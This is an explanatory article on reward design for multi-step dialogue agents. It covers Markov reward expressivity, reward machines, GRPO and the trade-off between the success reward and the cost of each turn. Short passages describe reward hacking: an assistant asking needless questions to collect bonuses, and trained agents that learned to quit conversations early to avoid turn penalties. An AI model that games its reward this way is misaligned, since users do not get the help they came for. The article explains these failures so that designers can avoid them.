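# Defining reward functions for multi-step behaviour such as sub-tasks in dialogue

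## What a reward function is, and what makes dialogue hard to reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores later. A reward function is the rule that assigns a score to what the agent does in a given situation. Developers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chat assistants, and in each case the reward function largely determines what the trained system does.

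A reward function for a game can be one line long. Writing one for a conversation that has to accomplish something, such as booking a trip, is much harder because its many messages depend on one another, and often nobody can tell whether it went well until it is over.

### From chess to conversation

In chess, the *state* is the position on the board and an *action* is a legal move. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* can be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole game, usually with later rewards counting for less. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, define the value of a state *s* as the average return that an agent collects from there if it follows its policy:

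V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With γ = 1, a win counts the same whenever it comes. With γ = 0.99, a win on the fortieth move is worth about 0.68 at the start of the game, and with γ = 0.9, less than 0.02. In a long task, a discount factor that is too low can make success at the end count for almost nothing at the start. States, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

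The same terms apply to conversation. Each message from the assistant is an action, and the user's reply moves the conversation into a new state. In the older systems that Gao and his co-authors survey, the agent chose from a list of actions such as "ask for the departure date", and a separate component turned the chosen action into a sentence. When the agent is a language model, the action is the whole message and the model is the policy.

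Unlike a chess player, who can see the board, an assistant cannot see what the user wants. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) therefore treats dialogue as a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The true state consists of the user's goal, what the user meant by the last utterance, and the history so far. The system never observes this state directly, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every turn.

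Suppose a telephone assistant assigns equal probability to a caller wanting to leave on the 13th or the 30th. It asks which date, and the speech recogniser returns "thirteenth". If the recogniser returns that word 80% of the time when callers say "thirteenth" and 20% of the time when they say "thirtieth", the probability of the 13th rises to 0.8. A second question with the same result raises it to about 0.94. Whether the second question is worth asking depends on how heavily the reward function penalises a wrong booking compared with another turn.

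Young and colleagues wrote about speech recognisers that got 15 to 30% of words wrong in places such as cars. Typed text avoids most of these errors, but the user's goal is still hidden, because users reveal what they want piece by piece and sometimes have not decided yet.

### Booking a flight and a hotel

Booking a flight and a matching hotel is a task small enough to follow in detail, but it already has most of the problems of larger tasks. In *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2017) trained agents to do it. In one of their sample user goals, two people want to fly economy from Toronto to Los Angeles on 4 September and need a hotel there from the same day. Each of these details, such as the origin, destination, date or number of people, fills a *slot*. Other slots start out empty, and the user expects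 the assistant to fill them, including the flight price, return date, hotel name and check-out date.

The assistant has to ask for what it does not know, propose flights and rooms, and confirm the details before it issues anything. It also maintains a *dialogue state*, the record of what the two sides have said, agreed and done. It does not control the order in which facts arrive. In a sample conversation from *Subgoal Discovery for Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning* (2018), the user mentions needing four tickets only after the agent has offered an outbound and a return flight from Lima to Curitiba.

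An obvious reward for this job is +1 if both bookings exist and meet every requirement, and −1 otherwise. This defines the task well, but it is hard for a beginner to learn from because it gives no sign of progress until a whole trip comes out right. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) credits earlier work by Sorg with distinguishing two uses of reward. A reward can define the task that the agent learns to solve, and it can also provide "bread crumbs" that let the agent learn efficiently. In the booking example, a small bonus whenever the assistant learns a new slot value would be a bread crumb. The 2021 paper concentrates on defining tasks, and proves that for some tasks no standard reward function exists.

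Intermediate rewards carry a risk because the agent maximises the total reward without distinguishing the designer's goal from the rewards added to guide it. A chess program that earned points for captures might take a queen even if this let its opponent checkmate it. An assistant that earned a bonus each time the user answered a question might keep asking questions after it had enough information to make the booking. Researchers call this *reward hacking*: earning high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

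### Four difficulties

**The reward comes late.** The traveller says 4 September, but the assistant records the 14th in its third message, and nobody notices until the confirmation arrives seventeen messages later. According to Gao and colleagues, the usual success reward is 0 on every turn except the last, so this conversation gets a single −1 that doesn't show where it went wrong. Working out which turn caused the failure is the problem of *credit assignment*.

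A reward that arrives so rarely, called a *sparse* reward, also slows early learning, because an agent acting more or less at random first has to stumble on a complete success. If a booking took twenty turns and an untrained agent had a 50% chance of acting acceptably on each, about one conversation in a million would succeed. Peng and colleagues gave their agents a head start with 100 conversations from a hand-written system. Even so, the agent that received no separate reward for finishing a sub-task succeeded in only 43.7% of test conversations with the simplest simulated users. A script that worked through every slot in a fixed order succeeded in 53.5%, but it took an average of 82 turns, compared with the agent's 46.

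**Sub-tasks constrain one another.** A hotel room from 3 September and a flight on the 4th are each valid bookings, but they don't fit together in one trip. Peng and colleagues give the examples that check-in must come after the flight lands and that the number of tickets must equal the number of hotel guests. These constraints distinguish their task from a conversation that merely covers several subjects. If a user books a hotel and then asks about Japanese restaurants, a designer can score the two parts separately and add the scores. For the trip, that sum would be wrong because it could reward bookings that are incompatible.

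**Quality has several dimensions.** In one of the sample conversations in Peng and colleagues' paper, the agent books the right tickets but jumps from the return flight to the hotel and back to the departure time. Peng and colleagues label the conversation a success but add that the agent does not behave naturally. Gao and colleagues report that designers usually combine several measures in a weighted sum, most often task success and number of turns, and more rarely qualities such as coherence. Designers then have to choose the weights, and even the sign of a weight can depend on the purpose of the conversation. A booking agent should finish in few turns, whereas Microsoft's social chatbot XiaoIce was optimised for more turns per session, as a measure of user engagement.

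Users differ in how flexible their requirements are. If the flight on the 4th is full, one traveller will accept the 5th, while another has a wedding to attend. Peng and colleagues simulated three groups of users. One had fixed requirements, one would accept alternatives for the flight and wanted to settle it first, and one did the same with the hotel. The agent that succeeded in 43.7% of dialogues with the inflexible users succeeded in only 34.0% and 34.8% with the two flexible groups. Flexible users were harder for the agent, even though they accept more outcomes, because revising requirements partway through gives it more situations to learn about and longer conversations to learn from. Peng and colleagues also explain the drop this way.

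### Practising on simulated users

The users in those experiments were *user simulators*, programs that play the user during training. Nowadays the simulator is often a language model. Developers rely on simulators because learning by trial and error takes many conversations. Some of the methods that Young and colleagues review needed around 100,000, far more than volunteers will complete with a half-trained system.

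Gao and colleagues describe a common design, the agenda-based simulator. At the start of each conversation, it draws a goal at random and hides it from the agent. It then keeps a stack of things still to do, such as stating the date or asking the price, acts on the top item, and updates the stack after each reply. Peng and colleagues took their 759 goals from recorded conversations between people planning trips.

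Simulation also makes the reward easy to compute. The simulator stores the traveller's goal, so a program can compare the finished booking with that goal slot by slot. The developer has no such record for a real traveller, and has to ask for a rating, guess from the transcript whether the booking met the goal, or train a model to guess.

Young and colleagues warn that training is extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a simulated user, so a system can do very well on the simulator it trained with and poorly with real users. They suggest testing on a different simulator from the one used in training. Testing on people is better still, though expensive. Peng and colleagues collected 225 conversations with 12 people recruited from their own institutions, and the agent that had done better in simulation also did better with them. That is encouraging, but 12 colleagues working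 from assigned goals may not behave like real travellers.

### How developers train language models on rewards

The reward for a language model can come from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices, then use its score as the reward when they train the language model. They usually add a penalty to keep the language model from changing too much from its starting version. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, dates this phase to 2022 and 2023, when a typical training answer was a single reply of about 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

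Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the result. They can use an *outcome reward*, which scores the final result, for example by giving a mathematics answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, learned from such rewards to produce long chains of reasoning. The method would also suit booking a flight and a hotel with matching dates, since a few lines of code can compare the dates.

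DeepSeek-R1's training used an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It works by comparison:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, say eight.
2. The reward function scores each one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, and usually divides by the spread of the scores. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. An update to the model makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

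If two of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Before the division, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The booking task's sparse reward causes the same problem, because when all eight trips fail, their rewards don't show which came closest to succeeding.

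GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. But outputs have grown, and single answers now range from about 500 tokens for easy arithmetic problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents that browse, call tools or write software take 10 to 100 or more turns, the environment responds after each one, and the total routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. One software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

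At that length, a single score for the whole run gives very little information. If one wrong tool call on turn 3 lowers the score, dozens of sensible actions after it get the same penalty. Zhang counts 56 methods published since January 2024 for assigning credit more finely, and describes the problem as having two levels: a method must find the turn that mattered, then the tokens within that turn. For the trip to Los Angeles, the method would have to find the third of twenty messages, then the "14" in it.

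## Stating the task and checking that a reward can express it

In a thought experiment by Abel and colleagues, a designer, Alice, first decides what she wants a learning agent, Bob, to do, and then looks for a reward function that will lead him to do it. This lets her ask whether any reward function would work before she spends time adjusting one. A developer who instead starts by picking numbers, such as +20 for a finished booking and −1 for each turn, has to wait and see what behaviour they produce.

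Alice can state her task in one of three forms:

- She can name a set of acceptable policies and treat all others as unacceptable. For the travel assistant, the acceptable ones might be those that always end with a flight and a hotel for the same day.
- She can order the policies, in as many grades as she likes, and leave some pairs unranked. A policy that books matching trips might rank above one that books nothing, which ranks above one that books a hotel for the wrong night.
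- She can order trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a single run, so in dialogue it is one conversation. She might ask for both bookings within thirty turns or, failing that, the flight within twenty.

A policy covers every conversation the assistant might have. A requirement such as "at most one caller in twenty gets a wrong booking" therefore applies to the policy, and a single transcript is not enough to check it.

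### Two days and two bookings

Suppose the flight and the hotel can each be booked for Monday or Tuesday, but only matching days are acceptable. The assistant books the flight first. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state and action, and here the state records only which booking comes next. The designer therefore chooses four numbers, r_F(Mon) and r_F(Tue) for the flight and r_H(Mon) and r_H(Tue) for the hotel.

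| Flight | Hotel | Acceptable | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Monday | yes | r_F(Mon) + r_H(Mon) |
| Tuesday | Tuesday | yes | r_F(Tue) + r_H(Tue) |
| Monday | Tuesday | no | r_F(Mon) + r_H(Tue) |
| Tuesday | Monday | no | r_F(Tue) + r_H(Mon) |

The totals of the two acceptable trips add up to r_F(Mon) + r_F(Tue) + r_H(Mon) + r_H(Tue), and so do the totals of the two unacceptable trips. If both acceptable trips scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have a larger sum, so no choice of rewards can rank the trips correctly. A discount factor doesn't help, because it multiplies both hotel rewards equally.

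Abel and colleagues use this example, with the labels swapped, to prove their main theorem, which is that each of the three forms of task includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four.

Their proofs also contain a check that a designer can do by hand. Suppose a reward function places every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. From any acceptable policy, the agent can reach the best policy by improving one decision at a time. Each step produces a policy better than an acceptable one, so the new policy must also be acceptable. Any two acceptable policies must therefore be linked by a chain of single changes that passes only through acceptable policies. No such chain links Monday–Monday to Tuesday–Tuesday, since changing either booking first produces a mismatch.

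Alice could avoid the problem by naming one right answer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. A reward of 1 for choosing Monday at each step makes Monday–Monday the best trip. But when the Monday flights are full, the assistant gets the most reward by booking a Tuesday flight and a Monday hotel. Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies for a related reason. Training seldom finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

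Markov rewards can express some tasks only in a looser sense, in which every acceptable policy beats the unacceptable ones but the acceptable policies don't all tie for best. Suppose the traveller asks that at least one of the two bookings be refundable. A reward of 1 for each refundable booking gives the four possible trips totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so all three acceptable trips beat the unacceptable one. No Markov reward can make only those three tie for first place. If giving up the refund on the flight doesn't lower the total, and neither does giving it up on the hotel, then giving up both doesn't lower it either, and the unacceptable trip ties too. Abel and colleagues prove this limit with an example of the same structure. An assistant maximising the reward of 1 per refundable booking would aim for two, perhaps at a higher price, when one would have been enough.

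### A test for small tasks

For tasks too large to work out on paper, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists:

1. For each policy that matters, it calculates how often the agent will take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight according to the discount factor. The policy's value is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
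2. It writes an inequality for each comparison in the task, requiring the better policy to beat the worse one by at least a margin ε.
3. It uses linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities, to look for the rewards that give the largest ε. If that ε is above zero, the rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

In the booking case, if the flight is on Monday, a Monday hotel must earn more reward than a Tuesday hotel, which requires r_H(Mon) ≥ r_H(Tue) + ε. If the flight is on Tuesday, the Tuesday hotel must earn more, which requires r_H(Tue) ≥ r_H(Mon) + ε. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, which is impossible for positive ε, so the algorithm reports failure.

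When Alice gives a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to ensure that they beat the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single decision. This is enough because any series of improvements from a worse policy to the best one has to pass through one of these.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input can be enormous. An ordering of policies can list every policy, and an assistant with ten decisions and five options for each has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. The algorithm also requires a model of how the environment responds to each action, and rewards that can be any real number. If the designer allows only 0 and 1, the problem for policy orderings becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Nobody could run this test on a language model talking to real callers, but a designer can run it on a sketch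 of the task with a handful of decisions, where a mismatch like the one above is easiest to find.

Abel and colleagues also measured how common the problem is in small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share that could fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose. Still, the pattern suggests that bookings may be hard to express with a Markov reward, because acceptable plans can differ in every detail and share only their internal consistency.

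### Adding memory

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes the theorem as a limit on one way of writing goals down. On that view, the remedy is to write the goal in terms of a richer state. If the dialogue state records the flight date, the designer can make the hotel reward depend on the flight: 1 for a Monday hotel after a Monday flight, 1 for a Tuesday hotel after a Tuesday flight, and 0 for the rest. Matching trips then total 1 and mismatched trips total 0. The reward is still Markov because it depends only on the current state.

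The chain of single changes now exists too. A policy has three parts: which flight to book, which hotel to book after a Monday flight, and which hotel to book after a Tuesday flight. Starting from Monday–Monday, the agent can first learn to book a Tuesday hotel after a Tuesday flight, which doesn't affect its bookings while it still chooses the Monday flight. Then it can switch to the Tuesday flight.

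A language model that receives the whole conversation as input already has the flight date in its state. The reward can still fail if whatever calculates it has less information. Suppose a *judge model* (a language model prompted to give scores) grades each message on its own. It gives "Your hotel is booked for Monday" the same grade after either flight, so the proof applies to these grades as it did to the four numbers. The judge's input must include the itinerary so far, or at least the dates.

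It is better to record only what the task requires. Recording the whole history is the most general fix, but Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on it are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. Even a table of ten slots with ten possible values each has ten billion combinations.

One way to write down that memory is a *reward machine*, described in full in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). The machine has its own finite set of states and moves between them when certain events occur. In the paper's running example, an office robot must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot picks up coffee. In the second state, reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping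 on a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward. The robot is therefore rewarded for reaching the office only if it has already picked up coffee.

A reward machine for the trip could look like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flight | assistant books Monday flight | Monday flight | 0 |
| No flight | assistant books Tuesday flight | Tuesday flight | 0 |
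| Monday flight | assistant moves flight to Tuesday | Tuesday flight | 0 |
| Tuesday flight | assistant moves flight to Monday | Monday flight | 0 |
| Monday flight | assistant books Monday hotel | finished | 1 |
| Monday flight | assistant books Tuesday hotel | finished | 0 |
| Tuesday flight | assistant books Tuesday hotel | finished | 1 |
| Tuesday flight | assistant books Monday hotel | finished | 0 |

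The reward depends on the past, but it is Markov with respect to the dialogue state and the machine state together, so the agent should take both into account when it chooses an action. Ordinary learning algorithms then work without change. They can also exploit the machine's structure. After a conversation with a Monday flight, for instance, an algorithm can look up what the same hotel booking would have earned after a Tuesday flight, and learn from both cases. (The hierarchical agents of Peng and colleagues handle constraints between sub-tasks by other means.)

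Somebody also has to supply the *labelling function*, which decides which events have just happened. Bookings are easy to detect because the airline's system returns a record. An event such as "the traveller accepted the price" is harder because a program has to find it in the text. If the program finds an agreement that never took place, the machine moves to the wrong state and gives the wrong rewards from then on.

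Reward machines can distinguish only histories that regular expressions, a simple language for describing patterns in sequences, can tell apart. Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting visits to a state as an example of what reward machines cannot do. A machine can count to three by having a state for each number, but it cannot count without a limit. For the same reason, a trip with thirty possible dates needs thirty flight states, one for each date. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends the machines to counting and to conditions with parameters, such as requiring the hotel date to equal the flight date, whatever that is.

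According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), ordinary reward machines output fixed numbers, so they cannot represent noisy rewards, which vary at random. A star rating is noisy, for example, when equally satisfied travellers give either four or five.

Too much expressive power can make a reward machine redundant. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier design by Zhou and Li, in which both the conditions and the rewards could depend on the entire trajectory. With such functions, a designer could in theory write the reward directly, without the machine.

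### When a single number is enough

Memory solves the problem of matching dates, but whether it solves every such problem depends on what the designer wants. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a *scalar* (single-number) reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

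They represent a goal as preferences between histories, which for an assistant are conversations. Since the same assistant will have good and bad conversations, the preferences must also cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of a matching trip and a 10% chance of none. Four of their conditions, or axioms, come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Each is worth testing on conversations.

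*Completeness* requires the designer to prefer one of every pair of gambles or judge them equally good, so having no view violates it. A designer may not know how to compare a conversation that found a cheaper hotel with one that was kinder to a traveller on the way to a funeral. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may be incomparable in this way. In practice, developers force a verdict by asking raters to pick one of two transcripts or by writing a rule.

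*Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, which rules out cycles. One careful designer can usually satisfy this, but a panel may not. If three raters rank three conversations A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single score can reproduce those votes.

*Independence* says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not change which one is preferred. A limit on average error rates breaks this rule. Suppose a company wants the fastest assistant that gets no more than 5% of bookings wrong:

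| | Speed score | Wrong bookings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful assistant | 6 | 0% |
| Quick assistant | 9 | 8% |
| Human agents | 2 | 0% |
| Half careful assistant, half human agents | 4 | 0% |
| Half quick assistant, half human agents | 5.5 | 4% |

If an assistant handles every call, the company prefers the careful one, because the quick one exceeds the limit. If human agents take half the calls, both arrangements meet the limit and the company prefers the quick assistant. Bowling and colleagues show the same reversal in a small abstract environment. If the company instead treated each wrong booking as equivalent to a fixed loss of speed, its preferences would satisfy independence, and a scalar reward would express its goal.

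Suppose a designer prefers a fast booking to a slow one, and a slow one to a leaked passport number. *Continuity* requires some probability of a leak at which the designer is indifferent between the slow booking and a gamble that yields either the fast booking or the leak. A designer who says that no gain in speed could justify any risk of a leak violates continuity. But that designer probably already accepts some risk of a leak by running an online booking service, so their rule against it may be less absolute than it sounds.

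If preferences meet these four axioms, a utility function u exists that gives each conversation a number, and the better gamble is always the one with the higher average. A reward follows at once: pay each turn the change in utility that it brings,

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

where h is the conversation so far and t is the new turn. If a flight alone has utility 0, a matching trip 1 and a mismatched trip −1, the hotel booking earns +1 or −1 depending on the flight. This reward can require a complete memory of the conversation.

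For a reward without that memory, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It says that when the same turn precedes two possible continuations, the difference in value between them may shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, but may not change direction. With all five axioms, and only with them, utility takes the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

which is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount can differ from turn to turn. The matching-dates task breaks the fifth axiom. After a Monday flight a Monday hotel is better than a Tuesday hotel, and after a Tuesday flight it is worse. Once each hotel booking carries the flight date with it, the four cases are four different transitions, and the conflict disappears. The theorem also covers a designer who observes more than the agent does, as when a user simulator stores the traveller's hidden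 goal.

### What memory cannot repair

The error limit in the table violates independence, one of the four axioms required even when the reward can depend on the whole conversation. A full record of the conversation doesn't fix this, because the error rate can only be measured across many conversations.

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about tasks with several objectives, each with its own reward. A single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ordering of policies only if that ordering corresponds to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express the task of maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold. It also cannot express a strict order of priority, counting how many objectives reach their thresholds, or judging a policy by its weakest objective.

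To see what goes wrong in the last case, suppose a company has to choose between three assistants. One averages 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for courtesy, one 0.2 and 0.9, and one 0.5 for both. Judged by its weaker score, the balanced assistant is best. But whatever positive weights the company puts on the two scores, one of the lopsided assistants gets a higher total. (Sending callers to the two lopsided assistants at random would average 0.55 on both scores, which looks better still, but every caller would get either a rude assistant or an inaccurate one.)

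Risk is less of an obstacle in dialogue than the theorems suggest. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble has a higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person may prefer the certain 5. Economists model this caution with a utility function that flattens out, such as the square root. The certain 5 then has a utility of √5, about 2.24, while the gamble's expected utility is half of √11, about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can produce this effect across all possible trajectories. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories identically, their returns differ only by a shift and a change of scale. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already won, and a Markov reward does not track that total.

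Skalse and Abate note an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where the agent never returns to an earlier state. A conversation fits this description if the state is the whole transcript, since each message makes the transcript longer. The developer can add up the points at the end, take the square root, and give the result as the only reward. Skalse and Abate consider the exception minor because building such a reward usually takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the result does not carry over to a different one. That objection is weaker for a conversation, because the scoring program needs only the finished transcript. Bowling and colleagues likewise say that a richer state fixes the problem in their example of a risk-averse goal.

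A third group of tasks concerns what the agent could still do. For example, "Keep the trip cancellable until the traveller confirms" requires that cancelling remain possible, whether or not the assistant ever cancels. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*. They prove that an ordinary reward can express a modal task in any given environment, but that no single reward can express it in every environment unless the task's dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. A designer who knows one airline's cancellation rules can list the bookings to avoid, but has to write a new list for the next airline.

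These results bear on a dispute about what scalar rewards can express. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities, including language. They held that one number can represent attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of objectives. In "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs, as with the balanced assistant, and that no scalar can represent a strict order of priority.

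Vamplew and colleagues concede that a scalar reward is enough for agents to develop and use language. But they argue that people use language for several conflicting purposes at once, such as persuading someone while keeping that person's trust, and that an agent with several objectives is far more likely to develop this more sophisticated use. They offer no experiment to support this, and language models trained on a single combined score manage some of it. Their practical argument is stronger. Even if some scalar reward would produce the right behaviour, a designer still has to find it, and specifying several rewards is usually easier than finding one number that captures everything. With separate rewards, a developer can also see which trade-off led to a bad decision and change priorities later with less retraining.

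The right reward for the travel assistant depends on why the company set its 5% error limit. If the limit is only a rough way of saying that errors are expensive, the company can subtract a fixed penalty for each error and use a single reward. If the limit is in a contract, the preference reversal in the table is not a mistake, and a fixed penalty per error does not express what the company has promised. The company then needs a method that treats the limit as a constraint. Skalse and Abate point to existing reinforcement learning algorithms that do this by keeping the error rate separate from the reward they maximise.

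## Setting the reward for success and the cost of each turn

The usual hand-written reward for a booking assistant consists of two or three numbers. The assistant receives S if the conversation succeeds and F if it fails, where F is zero or negative, and it loses a small amount c for every turn. The total reward for a conversation of T turns is therefore S − cT or F − cT.

Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert did much of the early work on this approach. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), they treated dialogue design as an optimisation problem, where the designer writes a function that scores whatever matters for the application and an algorithm searches for the strategy that scores highest. Later researchers often scored only success and dialogue length. Su, Gašić and colleagues gave 20 for success, 0 for failure and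 −1 for each turn in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016). Rojas-Barahona calls this the most common reward for task-oriented dialogue in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (2021).

Peng and colleagues used larger numbers for their travel assistant. They limited conversations to 60 turns and set the success bonus at twice the limit (+120), the failure penalty at the limit (−60), and the penalty for each turn again at −1.

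### When giving up earns more

Suppose an attempt at a booking takes T turns whether or not it works, and works with probability p. Its average return is pS + (1 − p)F − cT. An agent that ends the conversation on its first turn gets F − c. Without discounting, the attempt is better only if

p > c(T − 1)/(S − F)

The table gives the chance of success that an attempt must exceed under each set of numbers.

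| Length of attempt | +20, 0, −1 | +120, −60, −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 turns | 20% | 2.2% |
| 10 turns | 45% | 5.0% |
| 20 turns | 95% | 10.6% |
| 30 turns | not worth trying | 16.1% |
| 60 turns | not worth trying | 32.8% |

Under the common scheme, even a guaranteed success that takes 21 turns or more is no better than quitting, which earns −1. A success that takes 22 turns earns −2.

The p in this formula is the agent's current chance of success, which may be far lower than what it could achieve after training. Even with a threshold of 10.6%, an agent acting more or less at random does better by quitting than by trying. Peng and colleagues found that their untrained agents easily learned a policy that "failed fast", ending the conversation immediately to limit the turn penalties. An agent that always quits never sees a success, so it is unlikely to discover that trying can earn more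 reward.

They remedied this with the head start of 100 conversations from a rule-based agent, which they put into the store of past experience from which the new agent learned. They did not clear the store until the new agent succeeded at least as often as the rule-based one. Quitting on the first turn returns −61. The rule-based agent failed most of the time, but it still averaged −24.0 with inflexible users, and −42.9 and −49.3 with the two flexible groups, so its conversations showed that trying was better than quitting.

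Those averages also show why a designer needs to define a "turn" precisely. A scripted agent in the same experiments averaged more than 110 turns with one group of users, despite the limit of 60. The published rewards are consistent only if each −1 applies to a pair of messages, one from each side. Applying it to every message would have doubled the penalty per pair and roughly doubled the thresholds.

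Quitting is sometimes the right decision. If no flight exists on the traveller's date and the traveller won't change it, the assistant should say so and stop. Turns already taken don't affect this choice, because their penalty applies either way. Under the common scheme, with five turns to go, continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%, however long the conversation has lasted. The threshold falls if the agent can recognise failure early. If a success takes 20 turns but a failure becomes obvious after 5, the attempt is worthwhile above an 80% chance of success, instead of 95%.

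The same problem can arise in training a language model with GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose that each turn subtracts 1 from the reward and that, in a group of eight attempts, seven fail after 20 turns and one quits on the first. The average reward is about −17.6, so the attempt that quit has an advantage of +16.6 and the others have −2.4 each. The update therefore makes quitting more likely. Subtracting only 0.01 per turn doesn't help if the algorithm divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, because both shrink by the same factor.

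One way to avoid this is to subtract the turn penalty only when the conversation succeeds. Every failure then earns F, so trying has a higher expected reward than quitting whenever S − cT is greater than F, however small the chance of success. But the agent no longer has a reason to end a hopeless conversation promptly.

Discounting can also encourage short conversations. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no turn cost, a discount factor of 0.99 favours earlier successes, but any chance of success is still better than quitting. Combining a discount with a failure penalty is riskier, because the agent will learn to prolong conversations that are likely to fail. For example, with a failure penalty of −60, a turn cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, failing on the first turn returns −61, while failing on the twentieth returns about −35.

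Some tasks don't need a penalty for each turn. In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play a guessing game. The agent asked yes-or-no questions about an object in a picture, one program answered them, and another guessed the object from the answers. The agent earned a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. It could ask up to eight questions but learned to stop after 4.1 on average, sometimes too early when the picture contained many similar objects. Strub and colleagues suggest that extra questions made the guess worse because the answering program was wrong 21.5% of the time, which would mean that the success reward alone discouraged long dialogues. A travel assistant can't rely on this effect, because a pointless question wastes the traveller's time without necessarily harming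 the booking.

### Choosing the numbers

When a conversation can only succeed or fail and rewards are not discounted, the designer only has to choose how large the gap S − F should be relative to the turn cost. Multiplying S, F and the turn cost by the same positive number does not change the system's behaviour, and neither does adding the same amount to S and F. For example, with the same turn cost, rewards of +20 and 0 produce the same behaviour as +10 and −10.

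A designer can set that gap by finding two conversations that seem equally good. How long would a successful booking have to take before it was no better than an immediate "Sorry, I can't help"? If the answer is L turns, then S − cL = F − c, which gives

S − F = c(L − 1)

Under the common scheme, a success that takes 21 turns earns the same as an immediate refusal, while under Peng and colleagues' scheme this break-even point is 181 turns. A break-even point of 21 may be reasonable for finding a restaurant, since successful conversations in data that Su and colleagues collected averaged fewer than 10 turns. It would be too low for the travel task, where the best agent averaged about 43 messages with inflexible users, or roughly 22 from each side. A successful booking of that length would earn less than an immediate refusal.

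The designer will struggle to judge exactly how bad an 81-turn booking is, so they should check their answer against a more familiar choice. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) describes such a choice from an earlier study of two train-timetable systems. One system asked callers to confirm each detail ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while the other included the detail in its next question. The first succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers had no way to tell which difference mattered more.

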